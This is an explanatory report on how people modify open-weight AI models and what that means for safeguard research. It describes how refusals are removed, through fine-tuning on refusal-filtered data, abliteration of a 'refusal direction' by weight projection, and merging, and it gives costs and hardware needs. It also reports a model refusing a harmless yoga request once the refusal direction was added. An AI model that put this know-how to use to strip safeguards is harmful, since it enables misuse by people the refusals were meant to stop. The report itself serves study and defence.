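# How people modify open-weight AI models in practice, and how this compares with the attackers safeguard research assumes

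## Open-weight models and their safeguards

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train from scratch, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so people who want a model for a particular language, trade or machine usually start from an existing one. Open-weight models are also no longer far behind closed ones, which users can reach only through a service that the developer controls. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates that the gap in hacking ability is four to seven months, down from between six and ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

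### What a developer gives up

Current general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Their weights are numbers that each set how strongly one unit acts on another. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The languages a model can write, the facts it can reproduce and the requests it declines all depend on its weights. Releasing the weights means publishing the files that contain them. Anyone with suitable hardware and free software can then run the model without any connection to the developer.

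Developers of open-weight models publish the weights but usually keep the training data and training code, and the licence may restrict use, as Meta's does for Llama. Most open-weight releases are therefore not open source in the sense programmers use. People can still modify these models, because changing the weights does not require the original data.

A developer can withdraw a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version, and the change reached every user because they all relied on the copy on OpenAI's servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three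 million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI cannot replace that model for all its users. The company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged at the time that it can neither add protections after release nor revoke access.

Websites that host models can delist them, which Bengio and colleagues call a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated people will still find a copy that somebody re-uploaded or saved. Releasing a corrected version is similarly limited, because it helps only those who choose to install it.

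Developers also cannot monitor how people use copies of an open-weight model. When a company hosts a model itself, every request passes through its machines, so it can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It receives no information from a copy that someone runs on their own laptop. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers therefore cannot tell when someone has fine-tuned their model (trained it further on new examples) for malicious purposes, or trace a particular misuse to its source. Developers can still control testing and access before they publish the weights. Z.AI, an open-weight developer and one of the two organisations behind the framework, did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the full weights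 only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Refusals, missing knowledge and filters

Developers can put protection in a model's trained behaviour, in the choice of what it learns, or in software around it.

Trained behaviour here mostly means refusal. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to decline requests they consider harmful, such as help with a fraud. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can train it away or edit it out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues on why this might be easy. They explain that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. If so, a model that refuses to explain something still has the knowledge to explain it, and a person only has to remove the wrapper to get the explanation. Consistent with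 this, Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make the work laborious.

Another way to protect a model is to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Developers filter the training text beforehand, removing documents on dangerous biology, for example, so the model never learns their contents and has no suppressed ability for anyone to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered text and tested how well they withstood later training on harmful material. The UK AI Security Institute took part in this work, and its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering was more than ten times as effective as defences added after training, with no significant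 loss of performance. Filtering used less than one percent of the computing power that training took, but it also removed many harmless documents.

A person with the weights can still supply the material that filtering removed, either by training the model on it or by giving the model documents to use while it works. They must first have the material, though, which is much harder than removing a refusal. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering can provide durable protection when it covers a whole area of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. They also cite a test in which one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. A model needs no rare knowledge to write a threatening letter, so for requests of that kind refusal is the main protection that can be built into the weights.

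Filters are programs separate from a model's weights. A company that hosts a model can use them to screen each prompt before the model receives it and each answer before the user does, and to block either. Someone who downloads the model and runs it themselves can leave the filters out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such safeguards as trivial for users to disable. Some developers still publish a filter with the weights, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks this is worthwhile because it prevents accidents, stops unsophisticated misuse and gives companies a component they can build into products.

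### Modification and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks an unchanged model into answering a request it would normally refuse. The user might frame the request as role-play, translate it into another language or encode it. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, distinguishes jailbreaks from modifications by whether the effect is permanent. A jailbreak takes skill to write, and a provider may patch the weakness it relies on, whereas a change to the weights lasts. The altered model answers plainly worded requests from anyone, and its maker can share the file. The community calls a model "uncensored" when its maker has deliberately removed or reduced its refusals.

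The distinction between jailbreaking a model and modifying it is not always clear. People can also jailbreak a downloaded model, in which case there is no provider to patch the weakness. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers, which produces altered weights that the customer never holds. Still, because modification is permanent, one person's work can serve many people who could not have done it themselves.

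### Hubs, model cards and derivatives

People share models on model hubs, websites where anyone can publish or download a model. Hugging Face is the largest. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws on its records of 1.86 million models. About 67% of these had a model card, the maker's published description of the model, which may cover its purpose, training, performance and risks. The median card was roughly 240 words long. Cards for models derived from another model tended to be shorter than the parent model's card and to use more templates and automatically generated text.

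A derivative is a published model made by changing or repackaging another model's weights, and a modifier is the person or organisation that made it, whatever their purpose. Tags on a model's page can name its parent and the type of change, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 descendants in a tree of five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

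Most of this activity has ordinary aims. People shrink a model to run on a laptop, teach it an under-resourced language, or adapt it to legal drafting or medical notes. Bengio and colleagues add that running a model on one's own devices keeps sensitive data away from other companies' servers. The download figures are consistent with this but don't confirm it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with continued pretraining (a longer course of general training) and 4% to quantized ones. These categories show how a model was modified but not why, since a translator and a person removing refusals may both use fine-tuning.

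10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey running from January 2024 to March 2026, identified 12,360 Hugging Face repositories (published folders of files) connected with removing safety behaviour, including repackaged copies and some datasets. That is equivalent to about 0.7% of 1.86 million models, though the comparison is rough because the two collections have different dates. The larger collection also includes image classifiers and other systems with no refusals to remove, so the share among chat models must be higher. It would have to be far higher for removing refusals to be the typical reason for modifying a model.

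Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Tse and colleagues point to experiments in which fine-tuning on common, benign data had this effect. A firm that trains a model on its product catalogue may therefore make it more likely to comply with requests the firm would want it to refuse, and may never notice.

### Whom a safeguard has to stop

Whether a protection is good enough depends on who is trying to get past it. A threat model describes who an attacker is, what they want and what they can do. For example, an attacker might be a programmer with one well-equipped computer, free fine-tuning tools and a weekend to spend on making a model write fraudulent emails. If removing the model's refusals took months of work on a large computing cluster, this programmer would be stopped, but somebody with no technical skill could still download a copy from which a better-equipped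 team had already removed them. Tse and colleagues consider this sharing between strong and weak actors more important than the abilities of any one group.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that misuse assessments before release routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit, inconsistent or unsupported by evidence. Zhang proposes that developers specify in advance an attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The criticism concerns assessments of weapons and hacking risks, and whether it also applies to research on safeguards needs separate checking.

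So there are two questions. What do modifiers do to open-weight models in practice, with what data and equipment, and how far do the results spread? And do the researchers who design safeguards assume the right attackers? An answer to the second depends on the first, for which there are five kinds of evidence:

- Hub records cover the models themselves, the parents their makers declare and the number of downloads. Sokhansanj warns against reading downloads as users. Someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine each day may download it each day, and some repositories hide their figures.
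- Targeted counts start from a search for words such as "uncensored" in names, tags and descriptions. They miss any model whose maker avoids the vocabulary. 10a Labs sorted its search results with a single pass of a language model and did not check the labels against human judgement.
- Makers' own documentation can include the data, tools and hardware they used. Researchers lean on it for classification as well: Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, read models' descriptions to decide which ones were uncensored. The evidence is only as good as the maker's candour and patience.
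- Laboratory tests measure what a modified model will do. Sokhansanj put unsafe prompts to 20 modified models, a small sample from the 8,608 repositories in the same study.
- Observed use comes closest to consequences. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing program code, that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Published code shows that somebody built a tool, and much less about who runs it.

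All five miss private modification, which leaves no public record. 10a Labs lists private repositories, self-hosted models and direct downloads among what its survey could not capture. Sokhansanj points out that even a private deployment begins with a download from somewhere, but a download of an original model looks the same on the hub whatever the user does with it next.

Public derivatives probably give a skewed picture of how people modify open-weight models, because they come from people who want others to use their work or at least don't mind being seen. Companies that adapt models for internal use have little reason to publish them, and criminal groups and state agencies have good reason not to. Public evidence can therefore show which methods are common and cheap among people who share their results, but it is weak evidence about the most capable attackers, who may exist even if there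 is no trace of them on a model hub.

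## How the main modifications work

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that people usually change open-weight models by fine-tuning, merging or compressing them, and adds abliteration as a newer way to remove refusals. In practice, compression mostly means quantization. Fine-tuning can be done in full or with LoRA, which needs fewer resources. These five operations have very different requirements. Full fine-tuning takes training examples and a great deal of memory, while merging takes two downloaded models and an ordinary processor.

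All five modifications act on matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers that hold most of a language model's weights. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies it by its matrices and passes the result on. Matrices with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, each holding 16,777,216 weights, are common in models with several billion parameters.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

To fine-tune a model for writing database queries, a developer collects questions in plain English and pairs each one with the correct query. The training program feeds the model a question and measures the probability the model assigns to the correct query. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would raise that probability, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The program repeats this for every example, often going through the whole set several times. In full fine-tuning, every weight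 can change, so the result is a complete new model as large as the original. Full fine-tuning suits big changes, such as turning a raw text predictor into a chat assistant or adding a language.

Memory is the main obstacle. For each weight it trains, Adam, the usual training algorithm, needs to store the weight, its gradient (the calculated direction and size of the change), and running averages of the gradient and of the gradient's square. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, requires 1.2 terabytes of graphics-card memory, according to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). The weights alone take up 350 gigabytes.

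Their alternative leaves the original weights fixed and learns the change separately. If W₀ is an original matrix, fine-tuning produces W₀ plus some matrix of changes. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, requires that matrix of changes to be the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

The "rank" is the shorter dimension of the thin matrices. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Their product, BA, is 4096 by 4096, so every weight can still shift, but not independently of the others. Training updates only B and A, which together contain 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent as many as the 16.8 million in W₀. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and training begins from exactly the original model.

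This restriction reduces performance less than one might expect. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a trained model to a new task takes only a simple change, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in their tests on four model families, but the tasks were fairly narrow, such as classifying sentences, summarising conversations and writing database queries. Harder tasks require more trainable numbers, and as the rank rises, LoRA approaches full fine-tuning.

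LoRA reduced the training memory for GPT-3 to 350 gigabytes, roughly the size of the frozen weights alone. At the same memory per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 55 gigabytes for full fine-tuning and about 16 for LoRA. These figures are rough because memory use also depends on the software and the length of the training examples.

LoRA produces a small add-on called an adapter, which took up 35 megabytes in one GPT-3 set-up. A maker can publish the adapter alone, for people who already have the original model, or compute W₀ + BA once and publish complete weights, which run as fast as the original. Separate adapters save storage for anyone who keeps many variants. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes as one model with a hundred adapters, and 35 terabytes as full copies.

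### What the training examples contain

Whether fine-tuning removes refusals depends largely on the training examples. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* distinguishes two kinds of data that lead to uncensored models: harmful material, such as dangerous requests with complete answers, and ordinary examples stripped of refusals and other answers shaped by ethical norms.

Harmful examples give a model direct practice in answering harmful requests and may supply knowledge it lacked, while conversations with the refusals filtered out do neither. Instead, the model sees many answered questions and no refusals, so it learns a general habit of answering. This approach makes most sense when starting from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no chat training. Many conversation datasets consist of output from existing chat models, including their refusals, so a developer who trains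 on them unfiltered passes the refusals on to the new model.

A model trained on a filtered dataset may still refuse some requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse to a substantial degree. On that account, safety training strengthens an existing tendency to refuse.

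People also filter training data for reasons other than wanting harmful answers. The makers of Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, removed the built-in alignment from their training data. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, quotes their explanation that this improved performance and their warning that the model would probably generate problematic text if prompted.

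The distinction matters for safeguards because filtered data look harmless. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could scan customers' examples for dangerous content and find none. Similarly, a researcher who tests a protection only against training on harmful examples misses a method that needs no harmful material.

### Quantization

Quantization makes a model smaller without teaching it anything. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and 16 bits can distinguish about 65,000 values. Four bits can distinguish sixteen, so a program has to round each weight to one of very few levels. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, sets out the standard formula, which in its simplest version is:

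q = round(w ÷ s), and later w′ = s × q

Here w is the original weight, s is a scale, q is the whole number stored in the file, and w′ is the approximate weight the model uses when it runs. For example, suppose the weights are 0.32, −0.11, 0.06 and −0.70, the scale is 0.1, and q can be any whole number from −8 to 7. The program stores 3, −1, 1 and −7. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.7. The weight with the largest magnitude, −0.70, is unchanged, but 0.06 has grown by two thirds.

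The scale must be large enough for the largest weight it covers, so one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others that share the scale. The common formats therefore divide a matrix into small blocks, typically of 32 weights, and give each block its own scale. Adding a bit per weight halves the distance between levels, which cuts the expected squared error to about a quarter.

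A model's file size is roughly its number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. At 4 bits, they take up 4 gigabytes, plus the scales and a few parts that the formats keep at higher precision. Kurt's measurements of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are consistent with this, at 16.1 gigabytes in 16-bit form and between 4.7 and 5.1 gigabytes in four 4-bit formats. Many ordinary laptops can hold the 4-bit version in memory.

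Kurt made 13 quantized versions without any training, each in 27 to 43 seconds on a server with 96 processor cores. Some other methods, such as AWQ, first run sample text through the model to find the weights whose precision matters most. The average score on five benchmarks was 69.5 for the 16-bit model and between 68.0 and 69.2 for the 4-bit versions. It dropped to 65.5 for the smallest 3-bit version, which lost nine points on school arithmetic problems. None of the benchmarks measured refusals.

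People who run a model at home often get it as a GGUF file. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary processors and modest graphics cards. The file contains the weights and the information llama.cpp needs to load them. The program can read weights from the disk as it needs them, without first making a second copy in memory. Most GGUF files that people run this way are quantized, but the format doesn't require it, and Kurt used a 16-bit GGUF file as the reference.

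Quantization also reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning. The frozen weights account for most of the memory that LoRA uses, so a method called QLoRA keeps them in quantized form and trains an adapter on top. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this shrinks the frozen weights from 16 gigabytes to about 5, which makes training possible on a gaming computer.

### Merging

Merging combines the weights of finished models into one new model of the same size. The plainest version is a weighted average:

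W = (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂

W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two parents, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the second parent's share. If a weight is 0.40 in one parent and 0.60 in the other, an α of 0.5 gives 0.50, and the program repeats this for every weight. The parents need the same architecture because each weight in one must have a counterpart in the other.

It is surprising that this works at all. Two networks that developers trained separately may do the same job with their internal units in a different order. Averaging them then mixes parts that have nothing to do with each other, and the result usually performs terribly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why models fine-tuned from the same original escape the problem. Their units keep the roles they had in that original, and fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance.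 Under some assumptions about the smoothness of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), the loss of an equal average exceeds the parents' mean loss by no more than

(L ÷ 8) × (distance between W₁ and W₂)²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Close relatives are therefore safe to merge, and the possible damage grows quickly with distance.

Task arithmetic works with differences instead of whole models. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the term "task vector" for what remains after subtracting the original model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version. To merge two fine-tuned models, a person adds their differences to the original:

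W = W₀ + λ[(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀)]

λ is a scaling factor. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.56 in a model fine-tuned on medicine and 0.47 in one fine-tuned on French. The differences are +0.06 and −0.03, and with λ set to 1 the merged weight is 0.53. Subtraction is possible too: taking away a task vector weakens whatever the fine-tuning had taught.

Another popular method, SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), follows a curve between the parents. If two arrows of length 1 point east and north, their average points north-east but is only about 0.71 long, because the straight line between their tips cuts inside the circle on which the tips lie. SLERP moves along the circle, so the arrow halfway also has length 1. Applied to weights, this keeps the merged values from shrinking when the parents point in different directions. One number sets how far along the curve the result lies.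 *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) describes merges between a model that reasons at length and one that answers quickly, where this number sets the balance between the two. SLERP takes only two models at a time, so people repeat it in sequence to combine more, as *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) explains.

Merging appeals to people mostly because it takes few resources. It needs no examples or training, and *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) presents a toolkit that can do it on a processor with little memory. It is less clear whether merged models are much better than their parents. Song and Zheng report that merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards. For *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four original models with twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, merged random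 selections by six methods, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic produced reliable improvements, and these were generally below one percent. The two findings may be compatible, since someone competing on a leaderboard can try many combinations and publish the best, whereas Hitit and colleagues averaged over random ones.

Merging can also pass changes in refusal from a parent model to the merged model. If a parent's maker trained it not to refuse, that change is part of the difference that enters the merge, whether or not the person merging wants it.

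### Abliteration

Abliteration suppresses refusals by editing a model's weights directly. It grew out of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied what happens inside chat models when they refuse.

As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. The numbers are called activations. Unlike the model's weights, they depend on the prompt and are discarded afterwards. A list of 4096 activations defines a point in a space of 4096 dimensions. Researchers have found that directions in this space often correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as its language or sentiment.

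Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. They did this for 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from a model's activations made the model refuse harmful requests much less often, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Google's Gemma 7B replied to a request for three health benefits of yoga by saying that such information could be dangerous.

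The removal is a projection, an operation from school geometry. If x is the list of activations and r is the refusal direction with its length set to 1, the new activations are:

x′ = x − (r · x)r

The product r · x measures how far x extends along r. Suppose there are only two activations and the refusal direction points straight up, so that r = (0, 1). The point x = (3, 2) extends 2 units upwards, and removing them leaves (3, 0), with the horizontal position unchanged. In real models the direction doesn't line up with any single activation, but the calculation is the same. For r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from x leaves (3.2, −2.4), whose product with r is 0.

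A program could do this subtraction every time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that doing it once, on the weights that produce these activations, has the same effect. The edited model can no longer produce activations along the refusal direction. The community calls this weight edit abliteration.

Abliteration requires harmful requests, but no harmful answers and no training. Arditi and colleagues estimated the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under five dollars. Young compared several implementations on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and they took from about two minutes to just under two hours per model on one data-centre graphics card. People nearly always use the method to remove refusals, though Young points out that they include security testers and researchers who study bias.

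The edit is fairly precise. Most of the edited models in the original study scored about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects models learn to refuse.

But refusal did not depend entirely on the one direction. With Meta's default system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message), the edited Llama-2 7B complied with only 23 percent of harmful test requests, compared with 80 percent without the prompt. Using a system prompt made little difference for Alibaba's Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents, which might be refusal or something like "harm" or "danger".

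### One refusal direction or several

Later studies have disputed that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages, and found cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls refusal. These directions could still be variations on one underlying mechanism. Even directions at right angles to each other might interact, since removing one in an early layer can alter the other in later layers. The study therefore looked for directions where intervening on one leaves the others unaffected across layers, and found several. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) instead proposes that refusal consists of many closely related directions that need not be at right angles.

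*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal in a model's activations. When a jailbreak suppresses refusal, the activations may still represent the request as harmful. If abliteration works similarly, an abliterated model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refuses the harmful ones.

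Joad and colleagues partly reconcile the two sides. They computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and crime but also of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the models refuse more harmful and harmless requests. The style of the refusals varied, from moral objections to terse statements of confusion. Removing a direction had less uniform effects. After the direction for safety refusals was removed, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the other categories, such as incomplete ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core and add features of their own.

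Their three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and they make no claim about much larger ones. On present evidence, "one direction" is too simple a description of how models represent refusal. It is still a good approximation for someone who only wants to suppress safety refusals in a small or medium-sized chat model, and none of the critics deny that such edits work. The dispute matters more to defenders, because a safeguard that protects one direction may leave others unprotected.

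### What each operation needs, and how they combine

The hardware column assumes a model with about 8 billion parameters, and its memory figures for fine-tuning are the rough estimates from above.

| Operation | Data | Training | Hardware | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Examples of the desired answers | Yes, all weights | About 55 GB of graphics memory | Large changes in behaviour or language |
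| LoRA | Examples of the desired answers | Yes, often under 1% as many numbers | About 16 GB of graphics memory, less with a quantized base | Adapting to a task, style or subject |
| Quantization | Usually none | No | Ordinary processor | Running a model on smaller machines |
| Merging | None, but at least two related models | No | Ordinary processor | Combining the strengths of several models |
| Abliteration | Harmful and harmless requests, without answers | No | One graphics card, from minutes to under two hours | Removing refusals |

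Modifiers often build on one another's work. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes a model whose maker took an already uncensored model and fine-tuned it further on a dataset of harmful content. A longer chain, invented here for illustration, might run as follows:

1. Someone trains a LoRA adapter on fiction for an 8-billion-parameter chat model and folds it into the weights.
2. A second person merges the result with another fine-tuned version of the same chat model.
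3. A third abliterates the merged model.
4. A fourth quantizes it to 4 bits and publishes a GGUF file of about 5 gigabytes.

Only the first person did any training or needed examples with answers. Quantization comes last because rounding permanently discards detail, and the earlier steps work best on the full-precision weights. The final file's page on the hub may describe it only as a quantized copy of the third person's model, so users have to trace its parents one at a time to learn that it contains a merge or that somebody removed its refusals.

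## What derivatives on model hubs consist of

The four-step chain above is invented, but hub records show how often people take each step. The records cover everyone who publishes a model and names its parent, so the minority who remove refusals barely affect the totals. Hugging Face is also growing quickly. It took more than 1,000 days from March 2022 to reach its first million models and another 335 to reach its second, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). By late November 2026 it hosted more than three million, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey.

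### Family trees

Laufer and colleagues drew their family trees by treating each parent tag as an arrow from parent to child, marked as a fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge. The root, found by following the arrows backwards, is a model with no declared parent. A merge has two or more parents, so a family with merges isn't strictly a tree, and for some measurements they kept only the first parent listed.

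Their 2025 snapshot contains 191,072 parent-child pairs in which the child is a fine-tune. They give no separate totals for adapters, quantizations and merges, though they describe merges as considerably rarer than the rest. Their licence analysis allows a rough estimate, because it uses 320,065 pairs and appears to cover all four operations. If so, the other three operations accounted for at least 129,000 pairs, and fine-tunes made up at most 60 percent of the total.

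Most lines of descent are short. About 21 percent of the fine-tunes (40,922) were made from another fine-tune, and 6 percent (10,965) are at least three fine-tuning steps from their root. A few families are nearly 40 generations deep. Quantized models and adapters are much less likely to have descendants, which makes sense if people usually quantize last.

The trees are also very wide. The data contain about 120 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent, or an average of roughly 1,250 siblings per fine-tune. A few popular parents therefore account for much of the fine-tuning. A safeguard that survived fine-tuning would reach a large share of derivatives even if only the developers of those parents adopted it.

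Derivatives tend to have narrower stated purposes than their parent models. The tags on large original models often list many languages, while those on their derivatives list one or a handful, usually including English. The tags don't show whether a derivative has lost the ability to use the other languages or its maker didn't test them.

### Licences

In 15 percent of the 320,065 pairs, the child's licence differs from the parent's. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, and 84 percent of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Company licences such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama mostly come early in the order, and licences with few or no restrictions on use come later.

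When a derivative of a Gemma-licensed model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences. The Gemma licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits some uses, including generating sexually explicit content. Apache 2.0 and MIT have no such provisions, so labelling the derivative with either one may breach the Gemma terms.

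Laufer and colleagues infer that a preference for openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness would produce the same pattern, since a maker who always selects Apache 2.0 may never have read the parent's licence. Either way, someone who reads only the child model's page won't learn that the original developer prohibited certain uses.

### Which operations people download

A count of published models gives a failed experiment the same weight as a model that thousands of people run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* instead measures downloads, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Hub tags often omit how a model was made, so trained annotators described the 200 most downloaded models of each week by hand. These 2,875 models account for about half of all downloads.

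The table gives the percentage of downloads that went to models made with each method. One model can appear in several rows.

| Method | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA | 0.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Merging | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Quantization's share in 2025 was about five times its share in all earlier years combined. The share of parameter-efficient fine-tuning was 1.4 times its earlier level, while that of merging fell to 0.6 times. The 4 percent for quantized models in the first section is probably lower because it isn't broken down by year. Some of the parameter-efficient fine-tuning is of image generators, for which hobbyists have made thousands of adapters.

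Larger models help explain the growth of quantization. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloaded models are still small and need little compression, but a minority of users have moved to models that would not fit on their machines at full precision.

Intermediaries do much of this conversion, publishing developers' models in formats that other people's software can run. Three such organisations received more than 22 percent of recent downloads. This share is higher than the 12.2 percent for quantization partly because it covers only models less than a year old, and partly because repackaging doesn't always involve quantization.

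Developers do little of the converting themselves. In its summer 2026 survey, Hugging Face counted 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen's own team had published 54 of them, according to The AI Wire's news summary of the survey, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Many people who run an open-weight model at home are therefore running a third party's copy with rounded weights. If rounding damaged a safeguard, they would lose it even though nobody had attacked the model.

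### How many derivatives Qwen has

The number of derivatives depends on what counts as one. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. In August, it counted 151,448 in its summer survey, according to Constellation Research. That same month, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026).

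Hugging Face's narrower counts are consistent with each other. The summer survey found 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, the total would reach 170,000 in about three months, and the autumn survey reported more than 170,000. Alibaba's count may include more distant descendants or models on other hubs.

The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized copies and copies prepared for fine-tuning. Someone who starts from one of its Qwen copies may name Unsloth as the parent, so a count of Qwen's direct children can also leave out models built this way.

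### Repositories, downloads and users

The share of a hub that a type of model makes up depends on whether one counts repositories, downloads or users. Suppose a hub has ten fine-tuned models with 20 downloads each and one quantized model with 1,800. The fine-tuned models make up 91 percent of the repositories, but the quantized model has 90 percent of the downloads. If 1,500 of its downloads came from one company's automated tests, and every other download on the hub came from a different person, then the quantized model has 301 of the 501 users, or 60 percent, counting the company as one user.

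Downloads on real hubs are even more uneven. Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), another Chinese report on the summer survey. Of these repositories, 85.6 percent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. Repository counts therefore mostly reflect what people try out and publish, since nearly all downloads are of a small number of very popular files.

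Many of those downloads are automatic. According to The AI Wire, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts text into numbers for search, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports only 2.2 billion downloads for the whole hub over five years, because it counts each user at most once a day for each model.

The study also corrects for old software that keeps downloading old models. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M during its own tests, although hardly anyone uses that model. Many of the study's comparisons therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This excludes a lot of automatic traffic, but also downloads by people who have good reason to stay with an older model.

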